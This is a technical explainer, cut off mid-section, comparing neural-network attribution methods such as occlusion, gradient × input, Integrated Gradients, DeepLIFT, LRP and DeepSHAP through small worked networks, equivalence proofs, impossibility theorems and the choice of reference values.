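Geneticists use a form of occlusion called in-silico mutagenesis, which changes one DNA letter at a time and records the effect on the output. Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2021), in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, say it faithfully depicts how the model responds to a change, but warn that it reflects only single changes. If a sequence contains two copies of a protein's binding site and the network needs only one, breaking either copy alone leaves the output unchanged, and a reader of the map could wrongly conclude that the network ignores both.

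### Threshold: a small step past the bias

y = ReLU(x − 10)

At x = 9.9 the output is 0 and every method gives x a score of 0. At x = 10.1 the output is 0.1, but the slope has jumped to 1, so gradient × input gives x a score of 10.1. At x = 11 the output is 1 and the score is 11. Both scores exceed the output by 10 because gradient × input leaves out the bias of −10.

Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and both DeepLIFT rules give the input a contribution of 0.1 at x = 10.1 and 1 at x = 11. Under the Rescale rule at x = 11, the ReLU's input is 11 above its reference value and its output is 1 above, so the multiplier is 1/11 and the contribution is 11 × 1/11 = 1.

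Besides the jump, gradient × input hides differences in strength. Between x = 10.1 and x = 11, the output grows tenfold, but the score grows by only 9%. If the neuron detects a pattern, a match that barely passes the threshold will look almost as important as a much better one. The score exaggerates the weakest signals most: it is 101 times the output at x = 10.1, 11 times at x = 11 and twice at x = 20.

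### Minimum: both inputs are necessary

o = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂)

The ReLU term subtracts any excess of i₁ over i₂, so for positive inputs the output is the smaller of the two. For example, the output at (3, 1) is 1.

Occlusion gives (1, 1), because removing either input brings the output to 0. Near (3, 1) the ReLU is on and the network reduces to o = i₂, so the gradient and gradient × input are both (0, 1). Integrated Gradients also gives (0, 1), because i₁ is three times i₂ all along the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), so the output there depends only on i₂. Under Rescale, the ReLU's input and output both rise by 2, so its multiplier is 1. The contribution of i₁ is 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, for a total of 0, and the contribution of i₂ is 1.

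RevealCancel separates the ReLU's positive term, 3, from its negative term, −1:

Δh⁺ = ½(3 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 2.5

Δh⁻ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 3) = −0.5

The first input now keeps 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and the second gets 0.5. These are also the Shapley values.

Shrikumar and colleagues consider (0, 1) misleading, because i₂ could lower the ReLU's output only after i₁ had raised it. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. The bicycle example partly supports Sundararajan and colleagues. (0, 1) is useful for deciding what to buy next, since a second pair of wheels would allow a second bicycle and a fourth frame wouldn't. But it is a poor account of what the finished bicycle required, because it gives the frame no credit.

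A less subjective objection to (0, 1) is that a small change in the inputs can flip it to (1, 0). Rescale and Integrated Gradients assign all the credit to i₂ at (1.01, 1) and all of it to i₁ at (1, 1.01), although the output is 1 both times. These methods avoid the jump in the threshold network but have one here. RevealCancel gives (0.5, 0.5) at both points.

But RevealCancel doesn't always split a minimum evenly. Suppose a linear neuron holds the minimum of i₁ and i₂, and a second copy of the network takes the minimum of that neuron and i₃. At (3, 2, 1) the output is again 1, and all three inputs are necessary, so each has a Shapley value of ⅓. RevealCancel gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 because it divides the credit equally between i₃ and the neuron, then divides the neuron's half equally between i₁ and i₂. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) give the general reason in *Explaining Deep Neural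 Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm*: RevealCancel approximates Shapley values layer by layer and combines them with the chain rule, which Shapley values don't generally obey.

### Under-counting and double-counting

| Method | Saturation at (1, 1) | Threshold at 9.9 | Threshold at 11 | Minimum at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| Gradient × input | (0, 0) | 0 | 11 | (0, 1) |
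| Occlusion, one feature at a time | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Actual change in output | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Occlusion's scores add up to 0 in the saturation network and 2 in the minimum network, although the output changes by 1 in both. Either feature is enough in the saturation network, so removing one at a time has no effect. Both are necessary in the minimum network, so removing either one eliminates the whole output, and the same effect is counted twice. Each score correctly measures the effect of removing one feature, but it is not that feature's share of the output.

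Comparing the sum of the scores with the total change in output can expose the problem, but not reliably. For example, suppose a network adds the outputs of the saturation and minimum networks, each with its own two inputs. Its output rises by 2, and the occlusion scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The scores also sum to 2, because the under-counting in the saturation part offsets the double-counting in the minimum part.

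*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes single-feature occlusion as an average that puts all its weight on the case where every other feature is present. The opposite extreme adds one feature alone to the reference. This reverses both results, giving (1, 1) for saturation and (0, 0) for the minimum. With two features, the Shapley value is the mean of the two extremes, which is 0.5 for every input in both networks.

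### Removing features together

Removing both inputs of the saturation network at once lowers the output from 1 to 0, an effect that separate removals missed. In the minimum network, removing both inputs also lowers the output by 1. Removing either one alone did the same, so their effects must overlap. Comparing joint and separate removals therefore distinguishes the two cases, but joint removal scores the pair, and another rule has to divide that score between the features.

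The drawback is the amount of computation, as NVIDIA's slides *Understanding genome regulation with interpretable deep learning* note for the saturation network. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels. Testing pairs also isn't enough if any one of three features can sustain the output, because removing any two won't change it. Ancona and colleagues tested every combination for a network that rates the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features, such as age and voice measurements. Explaining the output for each patient took 2¹⁸ = 262,144 runs of the network.

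Covering part of a picture with a larger patch is a compromise that takes little computation, because it removes many neighbouring pixels together. In their 2017 comparison, Ancona and colleagues occluded a photograph with grey squares of several sizes. Only the larger squares produced maps that concentrated on the main subject, as one would expect if neighbouring pixels can substitute for one another. But a larger patch doesn't help when the interchangeable features are far apart, such as two copies of an object at opposite edges of the picture. It also loses detail, since all the pixels under it share one measurement.

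DeepLIFT recovers the 0.5 for each input of the saturation network without searching through combinations, because it uses the activations inside the network.

### When Rescale is the better rule

RevealCancel has the best entries in the table, but Shrikumar and colleagues prefer Rescale when a neuron is off and its input is only noise. A DNA filter that detects an eight-letter word shows how much noise RevealCancel can let through. Suppose each matching letter adds 2 to the filter's sum, each other letter subtracts 2, and the bias is −6, so the neuron switches on only with six or more matches. A stretch with five matches gives 10 − 6 − 6 = −2, and the neuron stays off. With an all-zero reference, Rescale gives every letter a score of zero. RevealCancel gives the matching letters a total of +2 and the others a total of −2, because the five matches alone would have brought the sum to 4.

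The same happens with four matches, except that the totals are +1 and −1. In random DNA with all four letters equally common, about 11% of eight-letter stretches have four or five matches. A 200-letter sequence would contain about 21 such stretches for this filter alone, and a convolutional layer has many filters. Later layers may shrink these scores, but the chance resemblances can still show up as scattered spots on the heatmap.

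In the minimum network, by contrast, the cancellation inside the ReLU is part of the calculation, and a method that ignores it misses a necessary input. The mixed setting for DNA follows this distinction, using Rescale on convolutional layers and RevealCancel on dense ones. For handwritten digits, Kundaje Lab uses RevealCancel on every layer.

The division by layer type is a rule of thumb, since a convolutional neuron can also weigh evidence. Shrikumar and colleagues saw less noise with the mixed setting on simulated DNA, but offered the noise argument only as a likely explanation. Prakash and colleagues wrote that earlier work had not investigated how much RevealCancel helps on real genomic data.

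### How often trained networks behave this way

A hand-built network can prove that a method sometimes fails, but not how often. In a trained network, a feature usually reaches the output through many neurons. If one saturates, others may still have a slope, so the feature's gradient shrinks without vanishing. "Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences", which introduced DeepLIFT, also uses these three networks to illustrate the method's advantages, and its results on handwritten digits suggest that saturation and threshold errors are uncommon on that task. Transformers multiply features together, but none of these networks does.

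A trained network shows some sign of occlusion's two errors. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross compared maps for a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits, estimating the Shapley values of 784 pixels in each of 50 images. Judged against their own approximation to Shapley values, occlusion seemed to give some areas too little importance and others too much. Interchangeable pixels would produce the scores that are too low, and jointly necessary pixels would produce those that are too high. But Ancona and colleagues didn't test for either cause, and they based their observation about areas on example maps.

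## What has been proved about how the methods relate

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule are mathematically identical on a network with one hidden layer, but they can differ on networks with more layers. This is why they give the same scores in every column of the table of small networks and on the toy network with inputs (3, 2). The proof is short once both methods are written in the same form, as Ancona and colleagues did in their 2017 comparison.

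### One formula for several methods

The slope of the output for feature i is a sum over all the routes from that feature to the output. Each route contributes the product of its weights and of the slopes f′(z) at the nonlinearities along it. Ancona and colleagues keep this sum but replace each slope with a ratio g that depends on the method:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × Σ over routes (product of the weights × product of the g's)

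In the table, z is the sum entering a neuron on the input, and z̄ is the same sum on the reference.

| Method | Reference | g |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | f′(z) |
| LRP, ε-rule | 0 | f(z) / z |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | the user's choice | (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄) |

The last line restates the Rescale multiplier and its chain rule. The line for LRP needs an argument. Under the ε-rule, a neuron j that holds a share Rⱼ of the output score (its relevance) passes this much to neuron i in the layer below:

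wⱼᵢxᵢ / (zⱼ + ε · sign zⱼ) × Rⱼ

The sum zⱼ includes the bias, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the toy network, the output of 7 splits into a relevance of 4 for h₁ and 3 for h₂. The sum entering h₁ is 6 − 2 = 4, so x₁ gets 6 and x₂ gets −2. The sum entering h₂ is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, so x₁ gets 3 × 3 = 9, x₂ gets 2 × 3 = 6 and the bias gets −4 × 3 = −12. The totals are 15 for x₁ and 4 for x₂, the same as with gradient × input.

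The ratio f(z)/z arises when a neuron passes relevance to the layer below. If neuron j's relevance is its activation f(zⱼ) times some factor m, then, ignoring ε, it passes xᵢ · wⱼᵢ · (f(zⱼ)/zⱼ) · m to neuron i. This is neuron i's activation xᵢ times a new factor, which is m multiplied by one weight and one ratio. Repeating this step down to the input gives the product in the formula.

Occlusion has no such ratio, but Ancona and colleagues write it as a feature's value times an average slope:

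S(x) − S(x with xᵢ = 0) = xᵢ × (average of ∂S/∂xᵢ as xᵢ alone moves from 0 to its value)

In the toy network, moving x₂ alone from 0 to 2 gives slopes of −1 for the first half and 2 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, which gives the score of 1 found earlier. The average slope was −0.4 for Integrated Gradients, which also moves x₁.

The formula doesn't cover RevealCancel, because no single g can describe a rule that gives positive and negative inputs to the same neuron different multipliers. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) notes that the formula also leaves out LRP's αβ-rule, which likewise splits contributions by sign.

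Products are another exception. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂). At (3, 1), with a zero reference, the output is 2. If DeepLIFT uses Rescale for the ReLUs and the ordinary gradient for the product, each input gets 2, so the attributions sum to 4 and completeness fails. The product rule in the 2016 DeepLIFT preprint gives each input 1, which adds up to the correct total.

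### When the formulas give the same scores

For a ReLU, f(z)/z equals the slope, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. The ε-rule therefore equals gradient × input in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, provided ε is negligible. This also holds with biases, as long as the rule assigns them their share of the relevance, as in the example. Leaving the bias out of the denominator would instead give (7.8, −0.8) for the toy network, the same result as Rescale.

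The equality does not hold for a sigmoid, which returns 0.5 when its input is 0. At z = 0.01, the ratio f(z)/z is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε-rule gave meaningless maps for networks with sigmoids, with the relevance concentrated on a few pixels, and suspected that these large ratios were the cause.

The ε-rule equals Rescale when the reference is zero, the network has no biases, and every nonlinearity satisfies f(0) = 0, as ReLU and tanh do. A zero input then produces zeros in every layer, so z̄ and f(z̄) are 0 and the Rescale ratio becomes f(z)/z.

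In a ReLU network without biases, both sets of conditions hold, so gradient × input, the ε-rule and Rescale all agree. Integrated Gradients also gives the same result, because multiplying the input by a positive number doesn't switch any ReLU on or off, so the gradient is constant along the line from zero. If we delete the −4 from the toy network, all four methods give (15, 4), which now adds up to the output, 19. The minimum network has no biases either, which is why all four methods gave (0, 1) there, while occlusion and RevealCancel did not.

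Citations of the theorem often omit these conditions. For example, *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) cites Ancona and colleagues for the claim that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is equivalent to gradient × input. The theorem doesn't prove this for networks in general. Biases alone can make the two methods give different results, as they did in the threshold and saturation networks.

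On a linear model, S = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, every slope and ratio is constant. With a zero reference, all the methods in Ancona and colleagues' comparison therefore give input i the score wᵢxᵢ, as they did for the two investments.

The methods agree on linear models, but their shared answer doesn't suit every purpose. Suppose x₁ records a signal plus interference and x₂ records only the interference. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly, and every method gives x₂ a score of −x₂, although x₂ alone carries no information about the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features suppressors and lists gradients, LRP, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values among the methods that assign them importance. DeepLIFT must do so too, since its scores on a linear model are the same. The score reasonably describes what the model uses, but a biologist would be wrong to treat x₂ as a marker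 of the signal.

### Rescale and Integrated Gradients

With one hidden layer, the output is

S = c + Σⱼ vⱼ f(zⱼ), where zⱼ = bⱼ + Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ

Integrated Gradients moves the input in a straight line from the reference. Each zⱼ is a weighted sum of the inputs, so it also moves in a straight line and at constant speed, from z̄ⱼ to zⱼ. The average slope of f over that movement is the total change divided by the distance:

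(f(zⱼ) − f(z̄ⱼ)) / (zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

This is the Rescale ratio, so multiplying it by the weights and by xᵢ − rᵢ gives the same score under both methods. The result holds for any reference, with or without biases, and for sigmoids as well as ReLUs. If zⱼ = z̄ⱼ, both methods use the ordinary slope. Sarpong and Commey list a different case of agreement, the limit in which the input approaches the reference, but with one hidden layer the methods agree at any distance.

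A second hidden layer receives the outputs of the first, and these may bend along the way. Take this network at (3, 1) with a zero reference:

B = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The inner ReLU for x₁ stays off for the first third of the path, while x₂ lowers the sum entering the outer ReLU from 0 to −⅓. The sum then rises, crossing zero halfway along the path and ending at 1. The outer ReLU is therefore on for only the second half of the path, so Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 3 × ½ = 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5.

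Rescale uses only the endpoints. The inner ReLU's sum rises by 3 and its output by 2, so its ratio is ⅔. The outer ReLU's sum and output both go from 0 to 1, so its ratio is 1, and the half of the path on which it was off has no effect. The scores are 3 × ⅔ × 1 = 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Both results add up to the output of 1. Rescale multiplies the averages from the two layers, which generally doesn't give the average of the product.

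How much this matters in trained networks has to be tested. In Ancona and colleagues' removal tests, the two methods usually behaved alike, except in networks that multiplied activations.

### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues compare B with a second network:

A = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

The only difference is that the 1 is subtracted after the inner ReLU instead of before it. When x₁ is at least 1, this makes no difference. When x₁ is below 1, both networks return 0. A and B therefore have the same output for every input, but not the same DeepLIFT scores:

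| Method, at (3, 1) | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| LRP, ε-rule | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| LRP, biases left out of the denominator | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Occlusion | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

A method has implementation invariance if two networks that compute the same function always get the same attributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives the usual reason for wanting this property, which is that attributions may otherwise carry information about the architecture. Saliency maps, gradient × input, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all have it, because their definitions refer only to the function. *Gradients of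 Counterfactuals* (2016) objected that DeepLIFT and LRP do not.

Sundararajan and colleagues say the problem arises because the chain rule fails for ratios of differences. The rule does hold along a single chain of neurons, because the middle difference cancels. It fails for the function as a whole when a neuron combines several inputs, as the outer ReLU does with x₁ and x₂.

RevealCancel works on this example but fails on some others. For a network that outputs the smallest of three inputs, it gave scores of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 because the network compared the first two inputs before the third. A network that compared the last two first would compute the same function, but the scores would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

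For LRP, the objection depends on the nonlinearity and on the treatment of biases. The ε-rule is invariant in ReLU networks, where it equals gradient × input, but not in networks with sigmoids. For example, σ(x) and ½ + ½ tanh(x/2) are the same function, with value 0.88 at x = 2. The ε-rule assigns all 0.88 to x in the first form, but in the second it assigns 0.38 to x and 0.5 to the bias.

Sundararajan and colleagues worry that training could produce either of two such networks by chance, so that heatmaps would differ for reasons that don't affect any prediction. In practice, though, a user normally has one trained network to explain, and the simplest ways to rewrite a ReLU network leave Rescale scores unchanged. Renumbering the neurons has no effect. Neither does doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights, because Δz and Δh both double and their ratio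 stays the same. To change the scores, a rewrite has to do something like move a bias across a nonlinearity.

Retraining a network changes its maps. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, found an average correlation of only 0.52 between maps from models trained with different random seeds. However, those models had similar accuracy but different outputs, so an invariant method could also have produced different maps. The invariance objection matters most when comparing DeepLIFT maps from two architectures, because the maps can differ even if the networks behave identically.

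Invariance is also one of the conditions in a uniqueness theorem that Sundararajan and colleagues take from the economics of cost sharing. The theorem concerns path methods, which add up the gradient along a path from the reference to the input, with no feature reversing direction. Path methods and averages of them are the only methods that combine invariance, completeness, a zero score for any feature the function ignores, and linearity (the scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the weighted sum of their scores). Integrated Gradients uses the straight line, which is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike.

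Shapley values also meet the theorem's conditions because they average over paths that change one feature at a time. The theorem therefore rules out DeepLIFT but gives no basis for choosing between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. Besides violating invariance, DeepLIFT can give nonzero scores to inputs that have no effect on the output. For example, a network that computes B − A always returns 0, yet at (3, 1) DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives its inputs scores of 0.5 and −0.5.

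### Why one number per feature is not enough

Ancona and colleagues define a property called Sensitivity-n, which covers the removal of any number of features, from one, as in occlusion, to all of them, as in completeness. An attribution method satisfies it if, for every set of n features, their scores add up to the fall in output when all n are set to zero. Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition. With N features in total and a zero reference, Sensitivity-N is the same as completeness. Integrated Gradients satisfies it, and so does DeepLIFT unless the network multiplies activations together.

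A method usually can't satisfy sensitivity-n for every n. Sensitivity-1 requires each feature's score to equal its occlusion score. Sensitivity-2 then requires the effect of removing two features together to equal the sum of their separate effects. Neither the saturation network nor the minimum network meets this requirement. Ten features allow 1,023 different removals, and ten scores can't match the effects of all of them unless the features' separate effects add up.

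Ancona and colleagues conclude that the methods in their comparison satisfy Sensitivity-n for all n only on models that behave linearly, but their proof wrongly assumes that every nonlinear model has two features whose effects aren't additive. S = x₁² + x₂² is a counterexample. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients give each feature its own square, so they satisfy the property for every n. Gradient × input doubles each score, as it did for a single square, and fails. The general obstacle for attribution is therefore interaction between features, since curvature alone makes only some methods fail.

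One response is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that group attributions can succeed there. The drawback is that a person or an algorithm must choose the groups.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) examines what can be inferred from a feature's score about the network's behaviour near the input, such as whether raising the feature slightly would raise the output, or whether the output responds to the feature at all. The paper concerns methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its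 own function.

Two models with a single feature are enough to convey the proof. The feature has the value 1 and its reference is 0:

rising: y = x

falling: y = 1.5 · ReLU(x) − 2.5 · ReLU(x − 0.8)

The second model's output rises to 1.2 at x = 0.8 and then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both models output 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But a small increase in x from the input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

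The theorem generalises this construction to any two patterns of behaviour near the input. A reader tries to tell from the scores which of the two patterns a model follows. For each pattern, the reader's success rate is measured on the model following it that is hardest to identify correctly. The two rates add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

The theorem has two main conditions. The reference must lie outside the neighbourhood in question, and the class of possible models must be flexible enough to vary freely between the reference and the neighbourhood, as ReLU networks of moderate size are. The gradient does distinguish the two models, because it is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a small enough neighbourhood, the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to the feature.

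The worst case may not be typical, so the paper also studies averages. It considers the models axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For a suitable reference distribution, a complete and linear score has the wrong sign for a local change in at least a quarter of cases.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether the methods could be used to predict if a small increase in a single feature raises the output, and if the output is unusually sensitive to small changes in that feature. SHAP, a Shapley-value method, and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Gradients did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to chance on images. The image tests concerned individual pixels, so the maps could still identify useful regions.

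Bilodeau and colleagues didn't test DeepLIFT or occlusion, and their theorem, which assumes a method is both complete and linear, doesn't strictly cover either. DeepLIFT is complete on networks without products, but it isn't linear in their sense. For example, if a network computes x₁ + x₂ + B − A, where A and B cancel, its output is x₁ + x₂, yet at (3, 1) DeepLIFT's Rescale rule attributes 3.5 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂ instead of 3 and 1. Occlusion is linear but not complete.

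This exception is only technical, because the proof uses models that are sums of one-feature functions. If each function has a separate subnetwork, DeepLIFT assigns each feature exactly the change in its function's value between the reference and the input. Occlusion does the same when the fill value equals the reference. Both methods give 1 for both the rising and the falling model, so their results don't distinguish the two models.

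The score of 1 is still correct as a contribution, since both outputs rose by 1 from the reference. The theorem formalises the difference between contributions and slopes by showing that a contribution measured from a distant reference doesn't determine what a small change will do. As a practical example of such mistakes, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's measure of survival, although such values can also arise when effects cancel.

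The proposed remedy is to run the model repeatedly on inputs close to the original. This works, but guaranteeing a reliable result takes many runs. For a watermark of ten pixels and a model whose output can't change too steeply, detecting a small effect with over 90% reliability takes an estimated 20,000 runs.

### Differences in assumptions

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem limits the conclusions a reader can draw from the scores. In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey summarise it loosely as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but Integrated Gradients satisfies both of the theorem's requirements.

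More usefully, they trace the disagreements between methods to five choices: what the absence of a feature means, which reference to use, which path to follow from it, which perturbed inputs to try, and what quantity to pass back through the layers. Every method has to make some of these choices, so they argue that which of two maps is correct usually depends on which assumptions one prefers. That fits the minimum network, where the scores (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) answer different questions. But it doesn't justify nonzero scores for a network that always returns 0, if the scores are supposed to describe the function.

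In their main example, Sarpong and Commey change only the reference. For the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients with the reference (0, 0) gives each feature ½. With the reference (1, 0), x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1, because only x₂ differs from its reference value.

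## What happens when the reference or the fill value changes

A network that takes a fixed number of pixels can't leave one out, so the user has to treat a pixel as absent by replacing its value. The replacement is called the reference in DeepLIFT and the fill value in occlusion. Ancona and colleagues point out that it is ambiguous because it must itself be a possible input. A black pixel, for example, could stand for missing information or belong to a black object. Saliency maps and gradient × input have no such setting, though gradient × input implicitly uses zero as its reference.

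### Features that match the reference

A feature equal to its reference value gets a DeepLIFT score of 0, because its difference-from-reference is 0. Single-feature occlusion that fills with the same value also gives 0, because replacing a value with itself changes nothing. Both scores are 0 however much the network relies on the feature.

For example, take a row of four pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and a network that detects a dark bar on a light background:

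y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄)

The picture (1, 0, 0, 1) has a black bar in the middle and gives an output of 2. All-black, all-white and all-grey pictures each give 0, so any of them could be considered neutral.

| Method | x₁ (white) | x₂ (black) | x₃ (black) | x₄ (white) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT or occlusion, black | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT or occlusion, white | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT or occlusion, mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
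| Saliency map | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a black reference, the black bar gets no credit for being detected. The contributions add up to 2 with all three references, so completeness can't help us choose between them. If we swap the colours so that the network detects a white bar on black, the black reference gives the bar all the credit. A black reference therefore favours light objects over dark ones, even when the networks do the same job.

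Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found this effect in photographs in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. They applied Integrated Gradients, which also multiplies by the difference between the input and the reference, to a network trained on ImageNet. With a black reference, the map for a killer whale left out the black parts of the animal. They also imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. For a patient whose blood sugar is 0, an all-zero reference would give that reading no importance, even though a level of 0 would be fatal.

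Occlusion with larger patches only partly avoids the problem. A black patch that lies entirely inside a black object still scores 0. If the patch also covers some of the background, the output can change, but the score applies to the whole patch. In the four-pixel picture, blackening x₁ and x₂ together lowers the output by 1, and a map would colour both pixels although only x₁ changed.

### Zero can mean different things

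Zero is the usual reference, but its meaning depends on how the data were scaled. In Shrikumar and colleagues' work on handwritten digits, 0 is the black background, so background pixels always score 0. Ancona and colleagues scaled the same digits from −1 for the background to 1 for the strokes, which makes 0 a mid-grey. In their Integrated Gradients map for one handwritten zero, the empty space in the middle of the digit has high scores, though those pixels would have scored 0 with the background as reference.

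Koenen and Wright list DeepLIFT among the methods whose results change when a constant is added to every input. This is true if the reference stays at zero. If the reference moves by the same constant, and the network's biases compensate for the shift, every activation and difference from the reference stays the same, and so do the DeepLIFT scores. Gradient × input has no reference, so its scores change.

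### References for images, DNA and text

Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing a reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Photographs have no common background as the digits do, and Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternatives:

- A blurred copy of the picture removes detail in a way that people readily recognise as missing information. But a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when blurred, so the inside of a smooth object gets little credit.
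- The maximum-distance image moves every pixel as far as possible from its actual value. No pixel can then match its reference, but the result is close to a photographic negative and still contains much of the information in the picture.
- Random noise favours no particular colour, although some pixels will match the picture by chance. Averaging over many noisy references reduces this problem.
- Other photographs from the training data show what the network normally receives.

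The reference can also be the picture itself with noise added. In a linear model, a pixel's score is its weight times its difference from the reference, so if the noise averages zero, the pixel's score averages zero too, however large its weight is.

For DNA, one option is to fill each position with the average letter frequencies, which were 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for A, C, G and T in Shrikumar and colleagues' simulated sequences. The earlier filter, with weights 3, 1, 1 and 1, now has an average weight of 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.6, so an A contributes 3 − 1.6 = 1.4 to the filter's sum and any other letter contributes −0.6. The score compares the letter present with an average letter. With an all-zero reference, an A would contribute 3 and any other letter 1, so every letter would look favourable.

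However, no real sequence has three-tenths of an A at a position. Shrikumar and colleagues also suggest shuffling the sequence several times, using each copy as a reference, and averaging the scores. Each copy is a possible sequence with the same letters, but without most of the short patterns that proteins bind to. Sometimes a copy has the same letter as the original at a position, so that letter scores 0 for that copy, which is one reason to use several.

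Language models convert words or parts of words into lists of numbers called embeddings. Ancona and colleagues removed a word from film reviews by setting its embedding to zero. An all-zero embedding may not correspond to anything the model received in training. The word can instead be replaced with the padding token, which fills up short texts to a fixed length. Models trained to guess hidden words also have a mask token, which they have learned to treat as a gap.

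### Averaging over many references

DeepSHAP averages scores over many references, so its scores add up to the network's output for the input minus its mean output for the references. Koenen and Wright illustrate this with a network that predicts daily bicycle rentals from the weather and the type of day. For one cold day it predicted 2,994 rentals, and the DeepSHAP scores added up to −1,416 because the prediction was 1,416 below the mean for the reference days. An all-zero reference would instead have compared this day with one that had no wind and no humidity.

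In DeepSHAP, a black pixel scores 0 only against references that are also black at that spot, so it rarely disappears from the map. DeepSHAP takes more computation than DeepLIFT because every reference needs its own backward pass. Koenen and Wright's package uses up to 100 references by default, so it may run 100 backward passes where DeepLIFT needs one.

According to Captum's documentation, DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values on the assumption that the features are independent. Suppose two features are always equal, both 0 in half the data and both 1 in the other half, and the model outputs the first. At (1, 1), DeepSHAP with references from the data gives 0.5 to the first feature and 0 to the second. Shapley values that take the correlation into account give 0.25 to each, because knowing either feature is enough to predict the output. DeepSHAP describes the model better, since the model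 ignores the second feature, but the values that account for correlation are more useful to someone asking which measurements carry information.

Averaging over references can also overstate the importance of irrelevant background. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that this often happens with *Expected Gradients*, the counterpart of DeepSHAP for Integrated Gradients, which takes its references from the training data. A simpler remedy is to average the maps for a black and a white reference, which gives every pixel 0.5 in the four-pixel example. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) describes that remedy but proposes a technique that doesn't need a reference.

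### An early comparison of references

Sturmfels and colleagues tested their references for Integrated Gradients on 1,000 photographs that the network had classified correctly. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with either a mean value or blurred pixels and measured how quickly the logit for the correct class fell. References from the training data and uniform random noise did better than most of the others. The blurred reference did about as well when the test also replaced pixels with blurred ones.

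That last result suggests that a reference has an advantage when the test removes pixels in a way that resembles it. In another test, they removed a box around the map's centre of mass. All the references performed alike and only slightly better than random maps, perhaps because the main object is usually near the middle of a photograph. They drew no conclusion about which reference was best. The blind spot also applies to DeepLIFT, but the rankings may not, because the 2020 study didn't test it.

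### Patch size and fill value in flood maps

For occlusion, the size of the patch matters as well as its content. Ancona and colleagues showed this by comparing small and large grey squares, but only in example maps for one picture. Schlegel and Hänsch studied patches more systematically in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (July 2026), varying their size, shape and fill for a network that finds floodwater in satellite radar images.

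The network, a U-Net, labels every pixel as water or background. Schlegel and Hänsch trained and tested it on about 450 hand-labelled images from eleven floods. They covered one part of an image at a time and measured how much the probability of water fell, on average, across the area the network had labelled as water. They left the covered part out of this average, so the score for a patch of water measured only how much it helped the network recognise water elsewhere.

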